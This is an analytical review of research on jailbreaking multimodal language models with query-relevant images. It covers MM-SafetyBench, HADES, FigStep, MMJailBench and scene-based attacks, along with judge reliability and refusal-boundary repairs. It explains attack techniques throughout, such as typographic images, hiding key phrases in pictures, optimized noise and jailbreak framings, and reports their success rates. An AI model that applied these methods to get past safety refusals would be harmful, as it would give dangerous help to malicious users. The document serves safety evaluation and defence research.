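# Query-relevant images and the safety of multimodal language models

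## The two 2024 attack studies and what they measured

Multimodal models are large language models that accept images as well as text. Many of them refuse a harmful request in plain text but answer it when a related picture conveys part of its meaning. Two papers at the 2024 European Conference on Computer Vision made this finding well known. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, built a benchmark to test for it, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, built a stronger attack called HADES. Both teams tested models from 2023, so their figures are outdated, but later researchers still use their data and dispute their design.

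### How a picture reaches the language model

The multimodal models in these papers typically have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors. A connector, sometimes just one small layer, maps those vectors into the input space of the backbone, which is the text-only language model on which the developers built the whole system. The backbone then processes the image vectors together with the typed text and writes the reply. Li and colleagues write this as

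y = M([W · E(i), t])

where i is the image, t the text, E the vision encoder, W the connector, M the backbone and y the reply.

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) describes three open models whose developers differed in which of these parts they trained. MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the connector. LLaVA's developers trained the connector and the backbone, but not the vision encoder. CogVLM's developers trained the connector and the extra vision modules that CogVLM has in every layer of its backbone.

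Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests such as those for weapon-making instructions, used text and came before training on images. The data that then taught the model to discuss images typically contained no safety examples. Developers had some reason to expect refusals to carry over, because the same backbone writes every reply, with or without an image. Gong and colleagues add that most of the popular open models were released without any rigorous safety assessment of the assembled system. This left room for jailbreaks, inputs that get a safety-trained model to give help it would normally refuse.

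### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a response judged harmful. With N requests, replies y₁ to y_N, and a judge J that returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other,

attack success rate = (J(y₁) + … + J(y_N)) / N.

The formula is simple, but whoever runs the study chooses the requests, the judge and the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare success rates that don't measure the same thing.

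The rate of harmful replies that a study reports depends on how many tries it allows. If a request has probability p of drawing a harmful reply on one try, the chance of at least one harmful reply in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.2, a study that allows five tries would report a rate of 67%, more than three times the 20% that a study allowing one try would report for the same model and request.

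The judge's errors also distort the reported rate. If the true rate of harmful replies is α, the reported rate will on average be TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α), where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe models, both at α = 0.5, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of each model's replies. The reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models.

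### Earlier attacks through the image

By 2023, several groups had already jailbroken multimodal models through images, mostly with optimized noise. The attacker computes small pixel changes that push the model toward a chosen kind of answer, much as earlier researchers had fooled image classifiers. The picture can show anything. The method takes computation and usually requires access to the model's weights or to a similar model.

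FigStep, which began circulating in late 2023, puts the whole forbidden request into a typographic image (an image of written words) and pairs it with an innocuous typed instruction. Gong and colleagues tested six open models on 500 questions about ten topics that AI companies' usage policies forbid. The average attack success rate was 44.8% for the typed questions and 82.5% for the images. People judged all the replies, and a request counted as a success if any of five tries worked, which makes these rates higher than single-try rates would be. On a 50-question subset, a single try succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and up to 60% of the time on the other two models tested.

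They also ran a control on that subset, sending all the attack's words as typed text with no image. The attack's success rate fell from 92% to 60% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 90% to 30% on a version of MiniGPT-4. Since the words were the same, the phrasing can't account for the difference on these two models.

### MM-SafetyBench

FigStep turns a whole instruction into a picture. Liu and colleagues tested whether a picture merely related to the request is enough for an attack to succeed. Their pilot on LLaVA-1.5, then the leading open multimodal model, used 300 harmful questions from three scenarios. They paired each question with two pictures, one from a Google image search for its subject and one picked at random from a dataset made to train LLaVA. With the random picture, the attack success rate was 5.1% on questions about illegal activity and 2.3% on hate speech, and it was much higher with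 the related picture. The term "query-relevant image" refers to an image that shows or spells out the subject of the request it accompanies.

The full benchmark has 13 scenarios from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, ranging from malware and fraud to health advice and government decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions. Liu and colleagues removed duplicates and any question that GPT-4 answered precisely, which left 1,680. They picked out the key phrase in each question and made three images from it: a picture from an image generator, a typographic image of the phrase, and the two stacked together. They then tested 12 open models on the resulting 5,040 text-image pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge. They stress that the method needs no adversarial optimization of the text or the image.

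The most complete results are for LLaVA-1.5. The first row below gives the paper's own averages for the 7-billion-parameter version, and the other two rows are unweighted means of the paper's figures for each scenario.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success rate | Text only | Generated picture | Typographic image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 scenarios | 41.0% | 45.4% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| Five scenarios on politics and professional advice | 88.4% | 92.2% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
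| The other eight scenarios | 11.4% | 16.1% | 55.2% | 55.6% |

For example, the illegal-activity scenario has 97 questions. When they were typed without an image, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to about 5 of them. It gave harmful answers to 22 with a generated picture, 77 with a typographic image, and 75 with both.

The middle row of the table is a problem for the headline average because the model already "failed" on 79 to 95% of questions without an image. These questions covered political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. Much of that failure rate comes from the criteria for a safe reply. In the two political scenarios, a reply counted as safe only if the model avoided the subject, typically by declining to answer. In the other three, the model had to say that it wasn't qualified to advise and add a warning, so an ordinary helpful answer about someone's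 symptoms counted as a successful attack if it left these out.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Vicuna, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, may have had too little safety training on these topics. A less alarming possibility is that high scores like these reflect the questions more than the model. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another set of test prompts drawn from usage policies, where the success rate without any attack reached 80 to 94% in some categories. They found that many of the prompts asked for nothing the policies forbid. Of ten prompts on political activities, they counted one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two clear non-violations. I see no reason to think MM-SafetyBench's advice scenarios avoid this problem.

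Those five scenarios had almost no room to rise, so including them in the overall average makes the images' effect look smaller. In the eight scenarios with plainly harmful subjects, the attack success rate rose from about 11% with text alone to about 16% with the generated picture and about 56% with both images. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 shows the same pattern more sharply, at 15.6% with text alone, 16.1% with the generated picture and 57.0% with both images.

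The typed text changed as well as the image, so the design doesn't support the conclusion that written words in an image are dangerous and pictures nearly harmless. In the text-only condition, the model got the original question, including the key phrase. In the image conditions, it got a reworded question that replaced the key phrase with a reference to the image. The comparison therefore mixes two changes, hiding the key phrase from the text and adding an image, and the main results include no condition that makes only one of them. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier benchmarks in general for the same reason. Each test item ties a particular wording to a particular image, so the success rate can't be used to separate their effects.

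The rewording also puts the generated picture at a disadvantage, because removing the key phrase from the text leaves the picture alone to convey what the question is about. A model that can't identify the subject from the picture has no harmful request to comply with. When Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dressed in Authority*, remade the benchmark's pictures with a stronger generator, GPT-4.1 still rated 70.2% of them too ambiguous to express the intended meaning. The 16% figure may therefore reflect unclear pictures as much as the model's caution.

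Misreading affects the comparison between models too. Some of the 12 models had low attack success rates, so Liu and colleagues examined their replies. Some had misread the words in the image. Others described the picture when the question asked for something else, or gave answers too thin to be useful. To distinguish these failures from real caution, the team also measured the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. A good model would have a high refusal rate and a low attack success rate, but none of the 12 had both. LLaVA-1.5 rarely refused anything, while IDEFICS, another open model, appeared safe because it produced text unrelated to the question.

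FigStep reports an example of this. CogVLM's attack success rate was only 8.2% on typed harmful questions, but its replies don't suggest good safety training, since the model kept reporting that the image contained no information. When it was given a typographic image that it could read, the rate was 87%. A low attack success rate on a weak model is therefore poor evidence of safety, and the rate can rise simply because a later version reads better.

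### HADES

Li and colleagues avoided the rewording problem in the first half of their paper. They had GPT-4 write 750 harmful instructions, 150 in each of five categories (violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse), each built around one key word or phrase. They sent each instruction unchanged in three ways: as text alone, with a blank image, and with a harmful photograph from the web that matched the key word. They also gave the instructions to each model's backbone on its own. They used Beaver-dam-7B, an existing model trained on human ratings of harmful replies, to judge the responses.

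| Attack success rate | Backbone alone | Text only | Blank image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.9% | 26.1% | 54.1% | 68.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.5% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4V | 1.1% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% |

Adding the harmful photograph raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful replies by 42 percentage points over text alone, while a blank image raised it by 28. For Google's Gemini Pro Vision and the open MiniGPT-v2, the blank image also produced most of the increase. The content of the picture mattered more for MiniGPT-4. The rate for GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, hardly changed across the three conditions, at 4.8%, 3.9% and 7.2% (36, 29 and 54 harmful replies out of 750).

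A blank image doubled the success rate in one study, but an irrelevant image apparently had no effect in the MM-SafetyBench pilot. In the pilot, LLaVA-1.5 scored 5.1% and 2.3% on two scenarios with a random picture, about the same as it later scored with no picture (5.3% and 3.8%). The studies' different questions and judges may fully explain the discrepancy, but this can't be determined from either paper.

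The two papers' results for pictures also differ, possibly because of how the requests were worded. A photograph raised LLaVA-1.5's rate to 68.1% in Li and colleagues' test, whereas a generated picture barely helped the attack in MM-SafetyBench. In Li and colleagues' test, the typed text still stated the full request, so the model didn't need the photograph to understand it.

The second half of the paper presents an attack, HADES, which combines a typographic image showing the key word removed from the text, a generated picture revised to look more harmful, and, where the attacker has the model's weights, a patch of optimized noise. With all three, the attack success rate was 90.3% on LLaVA-1.5 and still 82.5% on a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-Chat, a backbone with much more thorough safety training than Vicuna. Li and colleagues had to leave out the noise for the two closed models,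 and the success rate was 71.6% on Gemini Pro Vision and 15.1% on GPT-4V.

They added the attack's components one at a time, which partially checks the confound in MM-SafetyBench. They started with the full typed request plus a typographic image of its key word, which succeeded 65.6% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. Removing the key word from the text, so that only the image contained it, lowered success to 58.1% on that model but raised it from 31.1% to 37.6% on the Llama-2-Chat version and from 34.4% to 51.3% on Gemini Pro Vision.

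Li and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. LLaVA-1.5 sometimes misread the word in the image and answered a different, harmless question. Vicuna's safety training was also weak to begin with, so hiding the word from it did little to help the attacker. The backbone's own 28.9% in the table above supports the second reason. It also means that the model with the most dramatic numbers in both papers was not a good example of a model that reliably refuses harmful requests in text.

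The reliability of these rates depends partly on the judge. When three human annotators judged LLaVA-1.5's replies to the full attack, their success rates came within 3.4 percentage points of Beaver-dam-7B's in every category. This agreement supports the 90.3% figure, but it is weaker evidence for GPT-4V's rate, because most of GPT-4V's replies were harmless and a few false alarms would make up a large part of the successes counted. Gong and colleagues, judging by hand and allowing five tries, recorded an 18% success rate for GPT-4V on typed harmful questions alone, which is higher than the rate Li and colleagues recorded for it under HADES.

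The gap between GPT-4V and the open models is too large for such differences to explain, and newer models are just as far apart. Wang and colleagues tested 16 newer models with a different set of attacks, and the attacks' average success rate ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V.

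## Controlled comparisons of what the image contributes

Later researchers kept the request the same and changed only the image, which MM-SafetyBench did not do. They found that irrelevant images now have little effect, while related images still make many models more likely to give harmful answers. The size of the effect varies widely with the model and the wording of the request.

### Related and irrelevant pictures

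For MMJailBench, Wang and colleagues combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing them, such as a fictional story or an academic analysis, and five kinds of related picture. They delivered each instruction both as typed text and as an image of the text. They sent the resulting 16,320 inputs to each of 16 models. GPT-5 scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful jailbreak.

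In a separate comparison, the picture was left out or replaced with an irrelevant one. The middle column below shows the published success rates for this comparison. The last column gives unweighted means of the published results for all 16 models, which exist only for the related pictures.

| Picture | Published comparison | Mean of all 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | – |
| Nature photo | 35.5% | – |
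| Random noise | 35.5% | – |
| Blank | 37.0% | – |
| Dangerous context | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| Professional role | 43.6% | 44.0% |
| Task scenario | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| Identity credential | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| Authorization document | 47.7% | 46.7% |

Compared with no picture, irrelevant pictures raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points at most, and related ones raised it by 8 to 13. Since the request and its framing stayed the same, this is good evidence that the content of a picture matters. But the comparison with no picture seems to rest on only four models, so the evidence is narrower than the size of the benchmark suggests. The five published rates for related pictures exactly match the averages across Gemma 3 12B, Step3-VL-10B, Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern wasn't uniform even among these four, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a relatively high success rate with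 no picture.

The 34.8% baseline is much higher than the rate for plain harmful requests would be, because all six framings are known jailbreak techniques. Judging by the number of replies behind each figure, half of the "no picture" inputs still contained an image of the written instruction. The comparison therefore shows what a picture adds to a disguised request, whether the request is typed or written in an image.

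Wang and colleagues emphasize authorization documents, and suggest that models trust signs of legitimacy too much. The full results support this only weakly. Authorization documents had the highest rate on all four models in the published comparison, but on only four of the other 12. Across all 16, their rate was 1.4 points higher than that of pictures of dangerous contexts, compared with 4.5 points higher in the four-model comparison. On Gemini 3 Flash, they were the least effective of the five kinds.

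The small effect of blank images contrasts with the HADES paper's 2024 results, where a blank image raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 by 28 points. The models have probably changed, in that the mere presence of an image weakened refusals in some models from 2023 but rarely does so now. Another possible reason is that MMJailBench's framings had already weakened refusals, leaving less for the image to do. This seems less likely because *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) found that an irrelevant image also did very little with plain requests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3% of requests with no image, 0.0% with an unrelated natural image, and 28.4% with an image made for an attack. The largest exception mentioned is GLM-4.1V-Thinking, where the unrelated image raised the rate from 8.6% to 10.9%.

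### Wording and written instructions

In MMJailBench, the wording of a request affected the success rate far more than the choice of picture. Averaged over the 16 models, the success rate was 64% for requests framed as a fictional story and 23% for those framed as a system role. In an extreme case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave harmful answers to 0.7% of requests in the system framing and 91.4% in the academic framing, but its rate varied by only 3.4 points across the five kinds of related picture. No model's rate varied by more than 11.3 points across the kinds of picture.

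Instructions were less effective on average when placed inside an image, with a success rate of 40.6%, compared with 50.7% when the same instructions were typed. Misreading explains little of this gap. Models misunderstood 4.1% of the instructions in images and 0.4% of the typed ones, but after Wang and colleagues removed those cases, the rates were still 42.3% and 50.9%. Typed instructions also had a higher success rate in all 18 of the benchmark's harm scenarios.

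This is the opposite of the FigStep result on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, where the same words worked much better as an image. However, the average combines very different results across models. Switching between text and image changed the success rate by 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and by about 34 points on Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but by less than one point on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

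Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, sent 200 harmful requests to six models without any jailbreak framing, first as text and then as images of the same text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93% of the typed requests and 96% of the images. For four of the other five models, the text and image refusal rates were also within 4 points of each other. The sixth, GPT-4o, refused 96% of the typed requests but only 71% of the images. However, none of its valid replies to the images fully complied, and the refusal rate leaves out empty or unusable replies.

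They also tried switching the form of the attacker's messages during a conversation, for example from text to an image of text. In 24 comparisons with text-only attacks, switching never produced a statistically reliable gain. The images contained only the attacker's words, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of related pictures. But it does suggest that just moving a request from text into an image no longer gets it past most models' refusals.

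### One object, several objects and whole scenes

In *Scenes as an Attack Surface*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose that a coherent scene, in which objects and people take part in a recognizable activity, is a danger in its own right. To test this, they took 50 items from their benchmark, SceneSafetyBench, and reworded each harmful request to fit a scene. They then paired the same reworded request with a picture of one relevant object, a picture of several related objects that weren't interacting, or the full scene.

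| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, no image | 4% | 50% |
| Reworded request, no image | 0% | 44% |
| Reworded request, one object | 40% | 88% |
| Reworded request, several objects | 66% | 86% |
| Reworded request, coherent scene | 76% | 86% |

Without an image, Qwen3-VL-8B refused all 50 reworded requests. It answered 20 of them when given a picture of a single object, 33 with a picture of several objects, and 38 with a coherent scene. The increase from 20 to 33 is statistically significant (p = 0.0044), but the increase from 33 to 38 is not (p = 0.267). The second p-value implies that the model answered nine requests with the scene but not with the separate objects, and four with the objects but not with the scene, a split that chance could easily produce. On LLaVA-1.5, none of the differences between the three kinds of picture came close to significance,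 though the model answered so many requests with one object that there was little room for an increase.

The test supports the claim that relevant pictures can turn refusals into harmful answers and, on one model, that richer pictures do so more often. It doesn't establish that coherence matters. Wu and colleagues find a significant difference between one object and a scene on Qwen3-VL-8B, but a scene also contains more objects, so this comparison can't separate the effect of coherence from the effect of more objects. With only 50 items, the test could also have missed a modest effect of coherence.

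Another problem is that the images came from different sources. The scenes came from the benchmark, whose pictures were mostly from the web, while Wu and colleagues generated the pictures of objects with an image model. Differences in realism or detail could have contributed to the results. A cleaner test would use the same source for all the pictures and rearrange the same objects into a scene.

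The jump from 0% to 40% is also much larger than the 8 to 13 points in MMJailBench, probably in part because of the wording. MMJailBench's instructions stated the whole request, whereas Wu and colleagues wrote questions that relied on information in the scene. Without the picture, such a question may be incomplete, and a model may decline it partly because information is missing. But the original requests were complete, and Qwen3-VL-8B still answered only 4% of them.

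### Human red-teamers

In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), adding images did not make attacks written by people more successful overall. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 363 harmful scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Ford and colleagues ran both versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni, in English and Mexican Spanish, and nine native speakers of each language rated the replies. The attacks succeeded 24.4% of the time with images and 26.0% without, and the statistical analysis showed no credible overall effect of images.

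This is evidence against the idea that adding any image makes a model less safe. It is much weaker evidence about query-relevant images, because of the images the red-teamers chose:

- In 211 scenarios, harmful text accompanied a harmless image.
- In 89, the image contained text.
- In 63, a harmful image accompanied a harmless or ambiguous caption.

The first group resembles the irrelevant pictures in MMJailBench, which also had almost no effect. If harmful images raised the success rate by ten points and the other images did nothing, the overall rate would rise by less than two points. The two versions of a scenario shared an attack strategy but not necessarily exact wording, so the comparison is less tightly controlled than the one in MMJailBench.

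The models again differed. Pixtral Large did worse on text, with an attack success rate of 44.4%, compared with 38.1% with images. In English, the other three models' text and image rates were within 1.5 points of each other. The previous generation of models had shown larger differences, in both directions. GPT-4o's rate was 30.1% on text and 8.4% with images, while Qwen VL Plus's was 31.9% on text and 45.4% with images.

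Ford and colleagues also report that success rates fell between generations in three of the four model families. Their headline comparison exaggerates the improvement because it uses English results for the older models but combined English and Spanish results for the newer ones. In English alone, the rate fell from 62.4% to 50.5% for the Pixtral family, from 38.6% to 31.2% for Qwen, and only from 19.2% to 18.1% for OpenAI's models. It rose slightly for Anthropic's, from 10.7% to 11.3%.

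### How newer models fare

Success rates vary so much among newer models that an average across them is a poor estimate for any one of them. In MMJailBench, GPT-5 and GLM-4.6V were the two extremes, and the rates between them included 9.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30.5% on Gemini 3 Flash and 42.6% on Grok 4 Fast. Models from the same family can also differ widely. The rate was 19.8% on Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.0% on Qwen3-VL-Plus.

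Wu and colleagues reran the MM-SafetyBench attack and FigStep on nine models, using requests from eight harm categories. They also tested the models on all 400 image-question pairs in SceneSafetyBench. The table shows their results for the three closed models. The last column is calculated from their results by category.

| Attack success rate | MM-SafetyBench attack | FigStep | SceneSafetyBench | SceneSafetyBench without malware |
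|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.7% | 21.3% | 34.5% | 16.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.8% | 33.3% | 31.0% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23.7% | 37.7% | 58.5% | 44.8% |

The older attack still works, but it now succeeds on only about one in ten requests to the first two models. Even this count is generous, because Wu and colleagues tried each request three times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the average success rate per attempt must therefore be between 3.2% and 9.7%.

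SceneSafetyBench's own pairs succeeded much more often, but mostly because of questions about malware. These make up 110 of the 400 pairs and produced about two thirds of the successes on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Without them, the rates on those models are 17% and 14%, not far above the older attack. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's weakness extends across more subjects. The table's columns also use different questions, and Wu and colleagues don't give results for the 400 pairs with the images removed. The table therefore shows how well the models resist each test, but not how much the scenes contributed.

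Some later attacks do far better on stronger models. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack called CS-DJ, which puts text inside images, succeeded 66 to 83% of the time on all six models. Another, MML, had success rates ranging from 2.8% on Claude Opus 4.7 to 84.6% on GPT-5.5. Newer versions weren't reliably safer. All five attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, MML's success rate fell from 56.2% to 2.8%, but the rate for an attack called BAP rose from 7.9% to 43.6%.

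Gallivanone and colleagues conclude that models remain weak at handling harmful text embedded in images. Attacks with embedded text had the highest success rates overall, but they also disguise the request, and the team did not test them without an image. Images of plainly written requests achieved little in MUSE, so the disguise may matter more than the image.

### Why the same model gets different scores

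Attack success rates for the same model can differ widely on what is nominally the same benchmark. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 22.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 38.0% and 28.5% for the Apertus 1.5 models it introduces. Wu and colleagues got only 4.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B with the MM-SafetyBench attack, even though they allowed three attempts.

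The choice of questions could account for the whole gap. Wu and colleagues used eight of the 13 categories and left out the five on politics and professional advice, where LLaVA-1.5 had "failed" most questions even without an image. If Xu and colleagues included all 13, a 50% rate on those five would raise an average of 4.5% on the other eight to 22%. Differences between the judges could also have contributed.

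The studies in this section set very different thresholds for a harmful reply:

| Study | Judge | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (MMJailBench) | GPT-5 | Harmfulness of 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | At least 3 out of 10 for harm, and 3 out of 5 for both relevance and detail, in any of three attempts |
| Ford and colleagues | Nine people per language | Any harm rating above 1 out of 5 |
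| Gallivanone and colleagues | A trained harm classifier | The classifier labels the reply harmful; empty replies count as refusals |

Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 18.1% of the time in Ford and colleagues' English tests and 2.2% of the time in MMJailBench, even though MMJailBench wrapped every request in a jailbreak framing. The two studies used different prompts and defined success differently. Ford and colleagues counted a reply if one person found it mildly harmful, while MMJailBench counted only replies with actionable help. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) set an even lower threshold for answers with warnings, counting any that contained information a malicious user might find useful.

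Two judges can also disagree when they apply the same instructions to the same replies. Wang, Lin and colleagues gave 190 replies to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o classed 12.1% of them as full compliance, including all of the 4.7% that GPT-5.2 classed that way. The choice of judge therefore changed the measured rate by a factor of 2.6. Two people who labeled 50 replies also agreed only moderately about full compliance (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

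When researchers checked their judges against people, the overall rates were usually closer than this. In MMJailBench, the success rate as judged by GPT-5 was within 0.3 points of the human experts' rate. For SceneSafetyBench, three people judged 50 replies from one open model, and their majority verdicts gave a success rate of 78%, compared with 72% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Checks like these make comparisons within a study fairly trustworthy, since the same judge scores every condition, but they don't justify ranking models by taking one score from each paper.

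## Measurements inside models: why refusal fails

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why a multimodal model answers a request accompanied by an image when it would refuse the same request in text alone. The data used to teach the model to handle images may have lacked safety examples. Training on images may have eroded the backbone's safety training. Or an image may shift the model's internal representations (the vectors of activations it computes for an input at each layer) away from the region that triggers refusal. More than one explanation may be true, but only erosion implies that the model should also become less likely to refuse plain-text requests.

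### Missing safety data

Liu and colleagues suggested in the MM-SafetyBench paper that a related picture activates the connector, which developers typically train on data without refusals. Li and colleagues made a similar assumption when they designed HADES to exploit what they call the "less-aligned image side".

Later experiments come closer to testing whether safety data for the image pathway helps. In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained only the connectors of four open models on 200 safety examples with images. Average refusal of harmful requests with images rose from 38% to 71%, compared with 67% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data. The safety data therefore helped, although scores on a general test of visual questions fell by about 10%.

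Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, provide indirect support from a study of outputs. They asked harmful questions about pictures, requesting either a written answer or the coordinates of an object. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of requests for written answers but only 9.7% of requests for coordinates. Safety training on written answers alone lowered the refusal rate for coordinates to 1.8%. Safety training on coordinates alone raised the rates to 94.2% for coordinates and 95.6% for written answers. However, the model trained on coordinates refused 55% of harmless requests in a separate test, up from 15%.

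Refusal can fail to carry over to tasks of a kind missing from the safety examples. But Shayegani and colleagues tuned only the backbone, while Zhang and colleagues got their 71% by tuning only the connector. Training either part can restore refusals, so a successful repair doesn't show which part caused the failure.

### Erosion of the backbone's safety training

Li and colleagues argue that training on images damages the backbone's safety, and that the damage grows with the share of parameters tuned. MiniGPT-4's developers left the backbone frozen, while MiniGPT-v2's developers partly tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. With harmful images, the attack success rate was 23.5% on MiniGPT-4 and 43.9% on MiniGPT-v2. For LLaVA-1.5, the rate was 62.8% on a version tuned with LoRA and 68.1% on the fully tuned one.

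The two MiniGPT models have the same backbone, Llama-2-Chat-7B, but differ in more than tuning. The later model, MiniGPT-v2, has a different connector, a higher image resolution and different training data. Any of these could change how it responds to a harmful picture.

The LLaVA pair is a cleaner comparison, but the difference is small, at 40 of 750 requests. It shrinks to 2.4 points with a blank image. With text alone, the rates are nearly the same, at 26.1% for the fully tuned version and 26.7% for the LoRA version.

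In those text-only tests, LLaVA-1.5 answered slightly fewer harmful requests than its backbone did, which counts against the idea that training on images broadly weakened refusal.

MiniGPT-4 is an even clearer counterexample. Its backbone was frozen, so it couldn't lose its safety training, yet harmful images still raised the rate of harmful replies far above the backbone's 0.1%. Loss of safety training may have contributed in MiniGPT-v2, which gave harmful replies to 8.7% of text-only requests. But MiniGPT-4's rate also rose to 2.8% without images, so something other than tuning, such as the prompt format, probably explains part of MiniGPT-v2's increase.

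Tuning may teach a model to comply when an image is present without changing how it treats plain text. This narrower version of the idea remains possible, but it is hard to distinguish from the missing-data explanation.

### A shift away from refusal

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced CMRM, a method that treats the failure as a shift in representations. It estimates how an image moves the representation of the last token (the last piece of the input) and subtracts that movement at each layer:

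h′ = h − v

where h is the original representation, v the estimated shift and h′ the corrected representation. The shift can come from the individual input or from an average over a dataset.

Zou and colleagues (2025) gave a related account. According to *Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), they attribute the failure to "safety perception distortion", and their method, ShiftDC, corrects the shift in activations while the model runs. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, CMRM raised average refusal from 38% to 62%, and ShiftDC raised it to 63%. These gains are consistent with a shift, but they don't show whether images bypass a working refusal mechanism or stop it from working.

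Zhang and colleagues tested four open models on 972 harmful requests from eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. On average, the models' refusal rate was 31.6 percentage points lower with images.

They then checked whether the versions with images had become less clear. GPT-5.4-mini classified 97% of the harmful pairs as having the same intent, and Gemini 3 Flash classified 98% that way. GPT-5.4-mini also classified 83 to 98% of the non-refusals, depending on the model, as at least partly addressing the harmful request. The published percentages don't fit the full number of non-refusals, so this second check probably covered only a sample. On LLaVA-NeXT, only 25% of the replies fully addressed the request. Unclear images are therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall, but weaker models may have missed some of the meaning.

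The internal analysis had three steps:

1. Using text alone, Zhang and colleagues compared the representations of harmless requests with those of harmful requests that the model refused. They chose the layer where the two groups differed most and took the direction d from the harmless average to the refused average.
2. They pushed the representations of 20 harmless inputs along d until the model refused. The median push needed, τ, defined the refusal boundary. They measured τ separately for inputs with and without images.
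3. They counted how many harmful requests already lay beyond the boundary without any push.

| Model | Refused, text only | Refused, with image | Beyond boundary, text only | Beyond boundary, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.3% | 4.0% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

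The share of requests beyond the boundary roughly tracks the refusal rate, as expected if there were a shift, but this correlation alone does not show that a shift causes the change in refusals.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues intervened on the representations of 50 harmless inputs with images per model. When they pushed the representations by τ along d, the models refused 68 to 92% of these inputs. The models refused 0 to 8% after the same push in the opposite direction, and 0 to 18% after a push at right angles to d.

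The high refusal rates are partly built in, because τ is defined as a push large enough to make the model refuse about half of such inputs. The real evidence is the contrast between directions, which shows that a direction found from text still controls refusal when an image is present, so the mechanism hasn't disappeared. Only the boundary's direction comes from text, though Zhang and colleagues call the whole boundary text-derived. The test doesn't prove that images cause harmful answers by moving requests along d, since pushing any input far enough toward refusal might make the model refuse.

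### The repair as a test

If harmful requests with images fail to trigger refusal because they fall short of the boundary, moving them across it should restore refusals without much other damage. Zhang and colleagues trained the models to do this. They measured each input's distance from the boundary as

δ(x) = (e(x) − μ) · d − τ

where e(x) is the input's representation, μ the average for harmless inputs with images, and τ the boundary for inputs with images. A negative δ means that the input falls short of the boundary. The training penalized harmful inputs for falling short or going much too far, and harmless inputs for moving at all.

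Training on 200 pairs raised refusal on 772 held-out requests to between 99.2% and 100% on the four models. Average scores on two general visual question-answering tests fell by only 1.1% and 1.6%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty for falling short, refusal stayed near or below its original level on three of the models, although Llama 3.2 Vision still reached 81%. This result supports the diagnosis more than the high refusal rates do, because it links most of the improvement to crossing the boundary.

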